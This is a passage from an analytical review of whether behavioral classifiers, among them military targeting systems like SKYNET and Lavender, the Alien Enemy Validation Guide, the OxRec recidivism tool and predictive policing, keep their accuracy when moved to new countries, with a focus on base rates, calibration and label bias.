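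Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticized the test in the technology publication Ars Technica in 2016, saying that there were very few known terrorists to train and test on and that the results would be worthless if the same records were used for both. According to the slides, the analysts held each courier's identifiers out of training, which partly answers the second objection. The separation would still fail if two of the seven pairs of identifiers belonged to one courier who had changed SIM cards. Ball's first objection still holds, and a test on seven couriers who worked for the same leaders also can't show whether the model would find another group's couriers, even within Pakistan.

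The Ars Technica article suggested that SKYNET might be killing thousands of innocent people. Others replied that the slides describe an experiment, not a strike list, and the slides support that reading. The analysts called their findings "preliminary", wrote that much remained to be done, and did not link any score to a strike. The slides document a weak test, but they don't show what the agency later did with the model.

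### Lavender: what officers said and what the military confirms

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said that a system called Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and that at its peak it had marked about 37,000 people as suspects. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender had marked.

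The IDF, Israel's military, denied this description in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It said the "system" is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

Other evidence comes from Israeli officers speaking or writing openly. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, discussed a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said the military had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The presentation is hard to reconcile with the IDF's broad denial, although it doesn't show how officers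 used scores during the war.

| Claim | Evidence | The IDF's statement |
|---|---|---|
| A tool combines intelligence about suspected militants | The military's own description | Confirms it, as a database |
| Machine learning rated people in Gaza from 2021 | An officer's presentation, as Human Rights Watch describes it | Denies using AI to predict who is a terrorist |
| Scores ran from 1 to 100, and 37,000 people were suspects | Anonymous officers, in Abraham's report | Denies that the database is a list of approved targets |
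| The training data included civil defense workers | One anonymous source, in Abraham's report | Does not address it |
| A check found 90 percent accuracy | Anonymous officers, in Abraham's report | Does not address it |

The tool in the presentation used positive-unlabeled learning, a method for cases in which a developer has some confirmed members but no confirmed non-members. SKYNET's analysts had the same problem and simply assumed that random phones were innocent. A common version of positive-unlabeled learning begins by training a classifier to tell the labeled members from everyone else. If the labeled members are a random sample of all members, then

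P(labeled | X) = c × P(member | X)

where c is the share of all members who have a label. Suppose that a person's records give a 20 percent chance of being on the labeled list. If the military has labeled a quarter of all members, the chance that this person is a member is 80 percent. If it has labeled half of them, the chance is only 40 percent. The records alone don't reveal c, and the labeled members are unlikely to be a random sample, since intelligence services probably know more about commanders than about recruits. It is not public which version the Israeli unit used or how it dealt with these problems.

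The labels may also have been wrong. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team applied the term "Hamas operative" loosely, including to civil defense workers, whose jobs include firefighting and rescue. A model trained on such labels associates the communication habits of some public employees with militancy, so it will give high scores to other civilians with similar habits. More data labeled the same way won't correct the error.

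Another officer told Abraham that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a suspect had given a phone to someone else, such as a son or an older brother. People probably pass phones on more often in wartime. Human Rights Watch notes that people in conflict zones may suddenly change numbers or devices.

War could also change what the features mean. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, describes a similar "target machine". According to Human Rights Watch's summary, the signs that could raise suspicion include repeatedly changing phones or addresses. On October 13, 2023, the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to move south. A model that had learned before the war to treat frequent moves as suspicious would then have been applied to a population in which moving was normal. Human Rights Watch could not establish which features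 Lavender used, so this failure is plausible but not documented.

About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. Ynetnews also attributes the figure to random sampling. Because the sample included only people Lavender had selected, the reported 90 percent accuracy is a precision and doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. If that rate held for all 37,000 suspects, about 3,700 of them had no affiliation.

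It also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. In its statement, the IDF describes a lawful target as a member of an organized armed group or someone who directly participates in hostilities. Affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government, is a broader category. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the team that labeled the training data, they would have counted a civil defense worker as a correct result.

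A classifier's precision also depends on the score at which someone becomes a suspect. Abraham's sources said that the army kept changing that score, and an officer quoted by Ynetnews described constant pressure to provide more targets. In a hypothetical case, 90 percent of the 10,000 highest-scoring people are militants, but only 60 percent of the next 10,000 are. If the army doubles its list to 20,000, precision falls to 75 percent, and the 90 percent measured on the shorter list no longer applies.

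Even if the 90 percent figure were correct, it would not carry over to a country with a lower base rate. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 false alarms would be a false-alarm rate of only 0.16 percent. If the system had the same false-alarm rate in an equally large population with 500 militants, and detected 80 percent of them, only about 10 percent of the people it flagged would be militants. Abraham and Human Rights Watch describe the system's use only in Gaza, so they provide no results from a second population.

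*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the reported claims without access to the IDF's systems. It also argues that the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy. Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. If these critics are right, the army had little reason to measure errors closely.

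### Civilian deaths after Project Maven

When an army won't publish error rates, casualty records are another source of evidence, but they are hard to interpret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, examined alleged US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the US military reportedly introduced Project Maven there. Maven's models mainly detected people and vehicles in drone video and did not score individuals for affiliation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the figures, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), strikes rose from 64 in the two years before to 153 in the two years after, and the minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians grew from about one in seven to more than one in five. Deaths per strike also rose, from about 0.4 to 0.5,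 so the increase in strikes explains only part of the increase in deaths. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where looser rules applied to strikes. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so no one can compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules. The figures don't support the claim that Maven reduced harm, but they can't show that its models caused the increase. They also don't test an exported model, because the developers had trained Maven on drone footage from Somalia.

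### The Alien Enemy Validation Guide: a classifier on paper

In March 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, against members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. The Department of Justice's *Guidance for Implementing the Alien Enemies Act* (2025) required officers to fill in a scoring form, the Alien Enemy Validation Guide, to decide who was a member. The form became public as an exhibit to the *Declaration of Oscar Sarabia Roman* (2025), which a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union filed in a case against the deportations.

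The guide is a behavioral classifier that an officer calculates by hand, although some of its signs concern appearance or other people's statements. VERA-2R, a checklist for violent extremism, supports a professional's judgment without a cut-off score, whereas this form converts a total into a finding of membership. It has 20 items:

| Points for each | Signs |
|---:|---|
| 10 | Conviction for gang-related activity; admission to an officer; phone calls about gang business with known members |
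| 6 | Crimes committed with other members; written communication with known members; possession of the gang's written rules |
| 5 | Court records that identify the person as a member |
| 4 | Tattoos "denoting membership/loyalty"; insignia or dress "known to indicate allegiance"; police or intelligence reports that identify the person as a member |
| 3 | Credible statements from victims, community members or informants; financial transactions with known members |
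| 2 | Hand signs; graffiti; social media posts; detailed news reports; business with the gang; group photos with known members; living with known members; frequent association with them |

A person with eight or more points counted as a member, and a person with five or fewer did not for the time being. At six or seven, the officer had to consult a supervisor and agency lawyers before deciding. Tattoos and dress together were enough to reach eight points, but the officer also had to consult a supervisor and lawyers if all the points came from symbols and associations. A tattoo, a hand sign and a news report also added up to eight points, and did not require that consultation. A supervisor still had to approve every finding.

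Statistics offers a standard for choosing such points. If signs occur independently among members and among non-members, each one multiplies the odds of membership by a fixed ratio. Adding points has the same effect as multiplying those ratios if

points for a sign ∝ log [P(sign | member) / P(sign | non-member)]

Suppose that 60 percent of a Central American gang's members have a certain tattoo, compared with 2 percent of other young men. Having the tattoo then multiplies the odds of membership by 30, so it deserves many points. If 30 percent of a Venezuelan gang's members have such a tattoo, and 30 percent of non-members do too, it doesn't change the odds and deserves no points. Neither the form nor the March memo that introduced it cites data on these percentages or any test of the threshold.

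The real problem may be very close to this invented one. *Declaration of Rebecca Hanson* (Hanson, 2025) is testimony for the people challenging the deportations. Hanson, a sociologist, has studied policing and gangs in Venezuela since 2010 and has interviewed more than 200 police officers there, along with dozens of gang members and residents. She says that Venezuelan gangs have no history of using tattoos to mark membership, and that Tren de Aragua has no hand signs, insignia or typical dress. She suggests that the government confused Venezuelan gangs with those of El Salvador and Honduras, where tattoos have long signaled membership, and if she is right, this is a case of concept shift.

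Hanson also reviewed police bulletins that listed supposed signs of membership. One sign was a tattoo reading "Real Hasta la Muerte", the title of an album by a Puerto Rican rapper popular in Venezuela. Factchequeado (2025), a fact-checking outlet, reviewed two expert affidavits from the litigation and likewise reports that the experts found no evidence of members using tattoos for identification. Their testimony is expert opinion, and neither it nor the government's filings include a count of tattoos among members and non-members.

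Two units of the Department of Homeland Security disagreed about which signs indicated gang membership. A bulletin from the Chicago office of Homeland Security Investigations listed Chicago Bulls jerseys as a sign, Hanson says. But a Border Patrol bulletin from El Paso, dated October 2023 and attached to Sarabia Roman's declaration, attributes Bulls clothing, clocks and rose tattoos to Venezuelan culture and does not treat them as definite signs. It does list tattoos of trains, AK-47s and stars on the shoulders. An officer could therefore have given someone four points for a jersey, or not, depending on which bulletin the officer had read.

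An officer filling in the form could add four points for a tattoo and two for a social media photo of it, although the photo adds almost no new evidence. Several items depend on contact with "known members", a term that the form doesn't define. If officers wrongly identify one man as a member, his roommate can receive two points for living with him, two for frequently associating with him, and two more if they appear in a group photo with another supposed member. Those six points are enough for a possible finding of membership, so the first mistake could lead officers to mislabel the roommate too.

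Using a fixed threshold also assumes a base rate of gang membership. Hanson estimates that Tren de Aragua had at most 200 to 300 members between 2014 and 2017 and says that no reliable current estimate exists. Without one, nobody can calculate the probability that a person who scores eight points is a member.

The government's main defense is that officers did more than count tattoos. In *Declaration of Robert L. Cerna*, Cerna (2025), an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) official, testified that staff "carefully vetted each individual" and did not rely on tattoos, hand gestures or social media posts alone. He said they also used court records, surveillance, interviews, victims' statements and admissions. The White House press secretary similarly referred to "a litany of criteria" (Aspen Public Radio, 2025).

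Cerna's declaration gives this defense some support. He describes one deportee whom Chile sought through Interpol for kidnapping and criminal conspiracy involving the gang, which is far stronger evidence than a tattoo. But many of his other examples are arrests with no stated link to Tren de Aragua, and he doesn't report how many people qualified on which signs. He also concedes that many of the deportees had no criminal record in the United States. He attributes this to their short stay and argues that the lack of information about them "actually highlights the risk they pose", but this assumes they are members. A clean record can't be evidence of membership, because if having a criminal record makes membership more likely, not having one must make it less likely, even if only slightly.

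Court challenges could reveal some errors, but the procedure limits how many. The March notice stated that recipients had no right to a hearing, appeal or judicial review. An amended memo in April allowed them to petition a federal court for release. In *Declaration of Matthew L. Elliston* (2025), Elliston, an ICE official, said that people had at least 12 hours to say they wanted to file a petition and then at least 24 hours to file it. He knew of nobody who had wanted to file and been unable to. He also said that a Texas court had granted a petition from two people and that ICE had released them. Such rulings can't provide an error rate for the guide, because people who file within a day or two are not a random sample of those classified as members under it.

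## Do forecasts of violence and crime carry over to another country?

There are no published error rates from two countries for any of the threat models above, but there are for some tools that forecast violent reoffending. The best-documented example is the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec), which researchers at the University of Oxford developed in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009.

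OxRec uses 14 facts about a person. Some describe past behavior, such as violent convictions and drug use, and others describe circumstances, such as age, income and neighborhood. Each answer adds or subtracts a fixed weight, and a formula turns the total into a chance of violent reoffending after release:

chance = 1 − S^exp(sum of weights)

S is the share of people who would not reoffend violently if their weights added up to zero. In Sweden, S over one year is 0.7992, so a person whose weights add up to zero has about a 20 percent chance of reoffending violently within a year.

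### OxRec in three new countries

In *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019) tested the tool on Dutch offenders from 2011 and 2012. For *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2022) interviewed people in two prisons in Tajikistan and followed them for a year after release. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested the tool using prison and police records from the Thames Valley. The table gives the Swedish figures in parentheses.

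| Target population | People | Period | Violent reoffending | AUC | Original risk estimates |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| Netherlands, released prisoners | 9,072 | 2 years | 16% (21%) | 0.68 (0.76) | Too high |
| Netherlands, people on probation | 6,329 | 2 years | 11% (21%) | 0.68 (0.76) | Much too high |
| England, released prisoners | 1,770 | 1 year | 31% (12%) | 0.71 (0.74) | Too low |
| England, released prisoners | 1,770 | 2 years | 43% (21%) | 0.71 (0.76) | Too low |
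| Tajikistan, released prisoners | 970 | 1 year | 15% (12%) | 0.69 (0.74) | Too low |

OxRec's ability to rank people by risk carried over fairly well. When a person who reoffended was paired with one who didn't, OxRec gave the reoffender the higher score in about 75 of 100 pairs in Sweden and about 70 of 100 elsewhere. A locally built tool might not have done much better. The OASys Violence Predictor, which probation officers in England and Wales already use, has a published AUC of 0.72, equivalent to 72 of 100 pairs, although that figure comes from a different sample.

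The risk estimates did not carry over. Under the published formulas, a released prisoner whose weights sum to zero has a 20 percent chance of violent reoffending within a year in Sweden and an 11 percent chance in the Netherlands. In Tajikistan it is 50 percent or more, depending on time served. This is concept shift, because the same record implies a different probability in each country.

The original formula underestimated violent reoffending in Tajikistan at every level of risk, even though such reoffending was only slightly more common there than in Sweden. Comparing base rates alone would therefore have missed most of the problem. The formula's estimates were probably too low because the Tajik prisoners looked safer by Swedish standards. Only 8 percent had an earlier conviction for violence, compared with 53 percent in Sweden, and 64 percent had been employed, compared with 25 percent.

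All three teams then recalibrated OxRec by fitting the overall level and spread of its estimates to local outcomes while keeping its factors. In Tajikistan, calibration-in-the-large, a measure of average error that is ideally 0, fell from 1.76 to 0.11. The calibration slope, which is ideally 1 and shows whether the estimates are too extreme or too moderate, rose from 0.88 to 1.00. The researchers also re-estimated the weights for time served, which raised the AUC to 0.70, removed the remaining average error and left a slope of 1.09. In England, the average error fell from about 1.7 to 0, but the new estimates were still slightly too high for low-risk people and too low for high-risk people. In the Netherlands, the ratio of predicted to observed reoffenses became 1.0.

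These results are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers measured calibration on the same people they had fitted the formula to, so the average predicted risk was bound to match the observed rate. Finding out whether the corrected estimates hold would require testing them on a new group of released prisoners. Seena Fazel, who helped develop OxRec, is an author of all three studies. The tool is free and he reports no payment for it, but an independent test would be more convincing.

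The corrections also show that the Swedish factors were weaker elsewhere. Drug misuse raises the rate of violent reoffending by about 50 percent in the Swedish formula. After recalibration, it raises the rate by about 40 percent in Tajikistan, 37 percent among Dutch prisoners and 25 percent in the two-year English formula. The overall strength of the factors roughly halved in England, although Beaudry and colleagues describe their effects there as similar to those in Sweden, which may be true of their relative sizes.

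### What a high score meant

An AUC near 0.70 still leaves many errors once someone sets a threshold:

| Population and threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Base rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sweden, 2 years | 67% | 30% | 21% | 37% |
| Dutch prisoners, 2 years, threshold 10% | 91% | 68% | 16% | 20% |
| Dutch prisoners, 2 years, threshold 30% | 12% | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| England, 2 years, threshold 40% | 77% | 46% | 43% | 56% |
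| Tajikistan, 1 year, threshold 15% | 60% | 35% | 15% | 23% |

Precision was highest in England, mainly because reoffending was so common in the English data. A flag raised the chance of violent reoffending from 43 to 56 percent in England, a factor of 1.3, and from 21 to 37 percent in Sweden, a factor of 1.8. Quoting only precision could therefore make the English version look better than the original.

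In the Dutch rows, the tool's error rates depend heavily on the threshold. At 30 percent, it missed 88 percent of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently, and 73 percent of those it flagged did not reoffend violently. At 10 percent, it flagged nearly all the violent reoffenders but also two-thirds of the other prisoners. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. Beaudry and colleagues argue that false alarms are tolerable when the consequence is extra treatment or support, but this argument doesn't extend to longer sentences.

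### Filling in the same form with different facts

None of the three countries had data on all 14 factors. The Tajik data lacked immigrant status and neighborhood deprivation, so the researchers gave everyone the Swedish average for both. They justified this by arguing that these are the two weakest factors. In England, they used Swedish averages for education, income and severe mental disorder.

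Other information was available in both countries but wasn't equivalent. Swedish researchers had used diagnoses of mental illness and addiction. The Tajik study relied on interviews with prisoners, and the researchers took into account how common the disorders were in Sweden when setting the cut-offs. Tajik prisoners had also served much longer. Less than 1 percent had served under six months and 85 percent had served more than two years, compared with 69 percent and 4 percent in Sweden. A mass amnesty in October 2019 freed many Tajik prisoners early, which Beaudry and colleagues suggest is why time served predicted reoffending differently there.

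The conditions for this export were also unusually favorable. Trained clinicians interviewed each prisoner for about an hour, and every participant had complete data on the items the study collected. A prison service that adopted OxRec to save time would probably fill in the form less carefully.

### Recorded crime and crime

The largest apparent difference between the countries is England's high rate of reoffending, but this mostly reflects how the studies defined reoffending. The Swedish study counted convictions for violence, while the English study also counted people whom the police suspected of a violent offense. Official reoffending rates are similar in the two countries, and Beaudry and colleagues attribute the gap to their broader definition.

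Recalibrating to that label changed what the tool predicts. The Swedish version estimates the chance that someone will be convicted, whereas the English one estimates the chance that they will be either suspected by the police or convicted. The researchers defend suspicion as a more sensitive measure, since many violent crimes never lead to a conviction. But the police files also supplied some of the predictors, with officers' warnings about drugs, alcohol and mental illness replacing diagnoses. If officers record more warnings about people they know well and also suspect those people more readily, part of the AUC of 0.71 reflects police attention.

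The Tajik label has the opposite weakness. It counts only violent crimes that led to a new prison sentence, so it leaves out those that went unreported, went unsolved, or led to a lighter penalty.

The rate of recorded reoffending is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of offenders whom the authorities identify. Suppose 20 percent of released prisoners commit a violent crime in each of two countries. If the authorities identify 60 percent of them in the first country and 90 percent in the second, the recorded rates are 12 and 18 percent. A model calibrated in the first country will underestimate recorded reoffending in the second by a third, even though the true rates are the same.

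Missing records can also make a good ranking look poor. Suppose a tool has a true AUC of 0.75, 40 percent of people reoffend, and the records miss a random half of the reoffenders. A quarter of the people recorded as non-reoffenders then did reoffend. The tool ranks a caught reoffender above an uncaught one only half the time, so the measured AUC falls to about 0.69 even though neither the tool nor the people have changed. That drop is as large as most of those in the OxRec tests.

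If the police identify offenders more often in heavily policed neighborhoods, people from those neighborhoods will look more dangerous in the records than people elsewhere who behave the same way. A model trained on those records will learn this difference, and it will appear accurate when tested on similar records.

### The Dutch version in daily use

The Dutch probation service adopted OxRec in 2018. Its staff use the tool when they advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people, and ran it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The export seemed to have gone well, because before the adoption the service had commissioned a large local validation and the developers had recalibrated the formula.

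The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, found that the service had never used the formula correctly. Its software had swapped the version for prisoners with the version for everyone else. It also weighted drug problems at 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the forecast of reoffending of any kind.

Under the published formula for people on probation, someone whose weights add up to zero has a 43 percent chance of committing any new offense within two years, which counts as medium risk. The prisoners' formula gives the same person a 54 percent chance, which counts as high risk. The swap had the opposite effect on prisoners, making them look less risky.

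The Inspectorate measured the combined effect of the errors by running about 2.9 million possible combinations of answers through both the intended formula and the one in use. For reoffending of any kind, the formula in use put 21 percent of the combinations in the wrong risk category, 14 percent too low and 7 percent too high. For violent reoffending, it put about 6 percent in the wrong category. The simulation gave rare and common combinations equal weight, so these percentages are not shares of real people. They also show only how often the two formulas disagreed, and nobody has reported how well the faulty one predicted actual reoffending.

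Exporting the tool caused some of the problems. Dutch definitions differed from the Swedish ones for 11 of the 13 remaining factors. In Sweden, having a job meant paid work for at least four hours a month, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and caring for children. The service left out immigrant status to avoid direct discrimination and gave everyone 30.75 percent of its weight, because that share of the Swedish prisoners had been immigrants. It had no data on severe mental illness, so the software treated everyone as free of it and underestimated the risk for people with psychosis.

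Replacing a missing value with an average or a zero may do little harm in a study of thousands of people, but it produces wrong estimates for individuals. The Inspectorate argues that the service should have refitted all the weights after dropping a factor, since each weight depends on the others. The service could have done this with the records it had collected since 2018. It also applied the formula to suspects who had not been convicted, although the weights came from data on Swedish prisoners.

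Staff could depart from OxRec's result if they gave reasons, and their final judgment matched it in 78 percent of cases. They might have reached the same conclusions without it, but the software displayed the result immediately before asking for their judgment, and a training podcast compared the reliability of their own judgment to a coin toss. The podcast did not mention that OxRec puts a random pair of people in the wrong order about a third of the time.

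The Inspectorate did not examine whether the errors changed any sentences. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), an official named Westerik could not rule out that people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of them, but considered the likelihood "very low". The probation service decided to pause OxRec until it had made the improvements, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026). The Algorithm Register's *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* entry, last changed on February 16, 2026, lists the tool as "In development".

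### The dispute over neighborhoods

A second Dutch dispute was about what a factor indicates in a new country. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighborhood score could lead to ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas. The service replied that the Dutch version does not ask about ethnicity, and the responsible minister said that the score reflects a suspect's social and economic status.

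In a longer reply, *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment*, the developers Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe (2022) point out that one step up the ten-step deprivation scale raises the rate of reoffending by only 3 percent, and that adjusting for immigrant status did not change this in Sweden. They add that minorities make up a large part of the Dutch sample, so any systematic error against them should have shown up in the overall calibration plots, and it did not.

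The last argument is weak because opposite errors in different groups can cancel out. Suppose 100 people each receive a 30 percent risk estimate. Thirty of them belong to a minority, and six of those reoffend. Of the other 70, 24 reoffend. The total is 30, as predicted, so the plot looks perfect, although the actual rate is 20 percent for the minority and 34 percent for everyone else. Fazel and colleagues acknowledge that testing calibration within each group would settle the matter. The Swedish adjustment can't settle it, because the link between neighborhood and ethnicity may be stronger in Dutch cities.

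The Inspectorate concluded that neighborhood and income are probably proxies for race or nationality, though it did not establish that OxRec discriminated. It also concluded that Dutch equality rules allow their use only under strict conditions, including proof that they substantially improve the forecast. The service had not compared versions of OxRec with and without them. It defended the neighborhood score by saying it has a "minimal impact", which also made the score hard to justify as necessary.

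### Older tools and the meaning of "high risk"

OxRec's losses look small beside those of some older instruments. Fazel and colleagues cite field studies of the HCR-20, a 20-item guide for assessing violence risk, which found an AUC of 0.60 in both Belgium and Scotland. The PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist and one of the tools at issue in *Ewert v. Canada*, had an AUC of 0.55 in a field study of released prisoners, which is close to guessing. Small research studies had found AUCs of around 0.70 for such tools. The move between countries and the move from research to routine work, where raters have less time and training, probably both contributed to this decline. Fazel and colleagues developed OxRec, so they have an interest in the comparison.

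Risk categories carry over even less well than rankings. In studies of the HCR-20, the share of people rated "high risk" who were violent within a year ranged from 5 to 100 percent, according to Fazel and colleagues. Among people who scored 14 or more on another tool, the VRAG, the share who were violent ranged from 7 to 75 percent.

Dutch probation staff face the same confusion within a single office. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses, they also use the STATIC-99R, a points scale built mostly on North American data from 1957 to 2007. Its "high" category begins at a 19.6 percent chance of reoffending, while OxRec's begins at 30 percent for violence and 50 percent for any offense. The software shows staff the STATIC-99R category without the percentage. The scale had an AUC of 0.74 among Dutch offenders from 1995 to 2002, but nobody tested its calibration there. For two companion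 scales, the STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, the Inspectorate found no Dutch validation in the service's files. Yet staff's final judgments matched the results of these three tools in 82 percent of cases, more often than they matched OxRec.

### Why Canadian scales did worst next door

Canadian psychologists developed the Level of Service scales, which have been tested abroad much more than OxRec. They score offenders on criminal history and on circumstances such as work, family and friends. Olver, Stockdale and Wormith combined 128 studies of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. The scales predicted reoffending best in Canada and worst in the United States, with other countries in between.

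The result suggests that something else matters at least as much as cultural distance, since the United States should have been one of the easiest destinations if distance were the main obstacle. One such factor may be the quality of the outcome data. Canadian researchers can often use national criminal records, while an American study that relies on one state's files will miss offenses in other states. As in the example above, missing offenses lower the measured AUC even if the scale works equally well.

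Training is another possible explanation. A probation officer who interviews someone carefully and checks the file will produce a more accurate score than one who rushes through the form. Fazel and colleagues cite four field studies of one version, the LSI-R, in American corrections, with a typical AUC of 0.63. That result fits both this explanation and the first.

The third possible explanation is that the scales' developers, who worked mainly in Canada, were involved in the studies. They may have made sure that staff used the scales properly, or made analytic choices that favored the scales. Wormith was an author of one version. These explanations overlap, since a study in which the developers were closely involved is also likely to have well-trained raters and good records. Comparing averages by country can't separate them. A better design would have the same trained raters score people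 in both countries, and would count the same kinds of offense over the same period.

### VERA-2R in Australia

The closest available test of an exported threat tool involves VERA-2R, a checklist for violent extremism. It comes from Canada, and the Australian government has used it when asking courts to keep people convicted of terrorism detained after their sentences end.

In an Australian study, two raters used a checklist of warning signs to score 50 extremists, 74 percent of whom had been violent. Their scores agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the AUC was only 0.63, and its confidence interval included 0.5, so the checklist may have done no better than chance. Raters can agree closely on how many warning signs a person shows even if those signs have little to do with violence.

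The checklist detected 57 percent of the violent extremists and correctly cleared 69 percent of the others, which corresponds to 21 of 37 people and 9 of 13. Of the 25 people it flagged, 21 had been violent, which gives the reported precision of 84 percent.

That figure says little about the tool, because anyone who flagged all 50 people would have been right 74 percent of the time. In a group in which 5 percent are violent, the same detection and false-alarm rates give a precision of about 9 percent:

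0.57 × 0.05 / (0.57 × 0.05 + 0.31 × 0.95) ≈ 0.09

Even this calculation rests on four false alarms among 13 people, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 61 percent. The study was also retrospective: raters scored people after any violence had occurred, and case files tend to describe a violent person's beliefs and contacts in more detail than a nonviolent person's. A real forecast has to be made before such a file exists, so it would lack that detail.

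Emily Corner and Helen Taylor of the Australian National University had already examined VERA-2R and a second instrument for Australia's Department of Home Affairs, and in 2020 they reported serious doubts about the evidence for both. The department did not promptly disclose the report to people it was trying to detain with the help of such assessments, so their lawyers could not use it to question the experts who had relied on the tool.

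The department has defended VERA-2R. One argument for it is that the checklist is meant to organize an expert's judgment, not to produce a forecast by itself. An expert who knows the case may notice things that the total score doesn't reflect. Even so, a court would need evidence that experts who use VERA-2R predict violence better than experts who don't. The 50-case study did not make that comparison.

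### Forecasts of places

Police forces have also imported software that forecasts where crimes will happen. It scores streets rather than people, so it isn't strictly a behavioral classifier, but it is trained on the same police records and offers a second test of whether crime patterns carry over.

One crime pattern carries over to other countries. After a burglary, nearby homes are at greater risk for a short time, partly because burglars return to areas they know. Johnson, Bernasco and colleagues examined ten areas in Australia, the Netherlands, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States in 2007 and found that, in every area, homes within 200 meters of a burgled one faced a higher risk for at least two weeks. However, all five countries are wealthy, and their residents usually report burglaries.

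A reliable pattern is not enough to make a forecast useful. Police in Kent, England, began using the American system PredPol in 2013. In an early trial, 8.5 percent of street crime fell inside the small boxes the software marked on a map, compared with 5 percent for the boxes police analysts chose. But Kent dropped PredPol in 2018 because the force found it hard to show that the forecasts had reduced crime.

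Uruguay's interior ministry bought the same system, PredPol, for Montevideo and compared it with maps of past crimes, which the police could make themselves at almost no cost. According to a 2018 report by Ortiz Freuler and Iglesias, PredPol did no better than the maps, and the ministry stopped using it. This doesn't contradict the Kent trial, which compared PredPol with an analyst's judgment, because software can beat an analyst and still do no better than a simple map.

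The German system PRECOBS relies on repeat burglary. When a burglary looks like the work of a professional, the software marks the surrounding area for extra patrols. Swiss forces, including Zurich's, also adopted it. Gerstner's 2018 evaluation of a pilot in Baden-Württemberg found at most a moderate effect on burglary and could not clearly separate it from other influences. A drop in burglaries is weak evidence that the system works, because burglary may have been declining anyway. Counting correct forecasts is also unreliable, because a correct forecast looks wrong if a patrol scares the burglar off.

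Relying on recorded crime is a particular problem when such software moves to a country where people report less crime. Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries a year. In one, most households have insurance that requires a police report, and the police learn of 80. In the other, few people have insurance or trust the police, and the police learn of 40. Software trained on these records will send twice as many patrols to the first district, although the risk is the same.

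For burglary, the imbalance depends mainly on victims, but officers discover drug possession and similar offenses largely by looking for them. Extra patrols therefore produce extra records, which the software treats as evidence of more crime. A local test against police records would count the resulting forecasts as correct. To detect the error, a buyer would need a measure that doesn't depend on the police, such as a survey of randomly chosen residents in both districts about whether their homes have been burgled.

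## Do models built on phone and repayment data carry over to another country?

It is hard to tell whether a crime forecasting model works abroad, because the police help produce the outcome it predicts. Phone and loan data avoid much of this problem because researchers can ask subscribers what they own, how they feel or whether they are alone, and lenders know who has repaid. The inputs also resemble those of threat models such as SKYNET, which relied on call metadata and movements between cell towers.

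### Wealth in Rwanda and Afghanistan

Richer people tend to use their phones differently from poorer ones. Blumenstock, Cadamuro and On (2015), in *Predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone metadata*, used this difference to estimate the wealth of individual subscribers in Rwanda. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with surveyed wealth, according to the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026). *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024) lists later uses of the approach in poverty maps of Afghanistan, Guatemala and Bangladesh, and in aid programs in Togo and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

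In *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data*, Blumenstock (2018) tried applying a model built in one country to another. The Rwandan data came from 856 subscribers who answered a phone survey in 2009, and the Afghan data from 1,234 people whom a survey firm interviewed in 2015 and 2016. Blumenstock used software to turn two months of each person's phone records into about 350 features, then used gradient boosting to predict an index of household possessions from them.

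The Rwandan model explained 33 percent of the variation in wealth among Rwandans, and the Afghan model did about as well among Afghans. But the Rwandan model explained only 5 percent of the variation among Afghans, and the Afghan model only 7 percent among Rwandans. If these figures are squared correlations, the Rwandan model's correlation with wealth fell from about 0.57 in Rwanda to 0.22 in Afghanistan.

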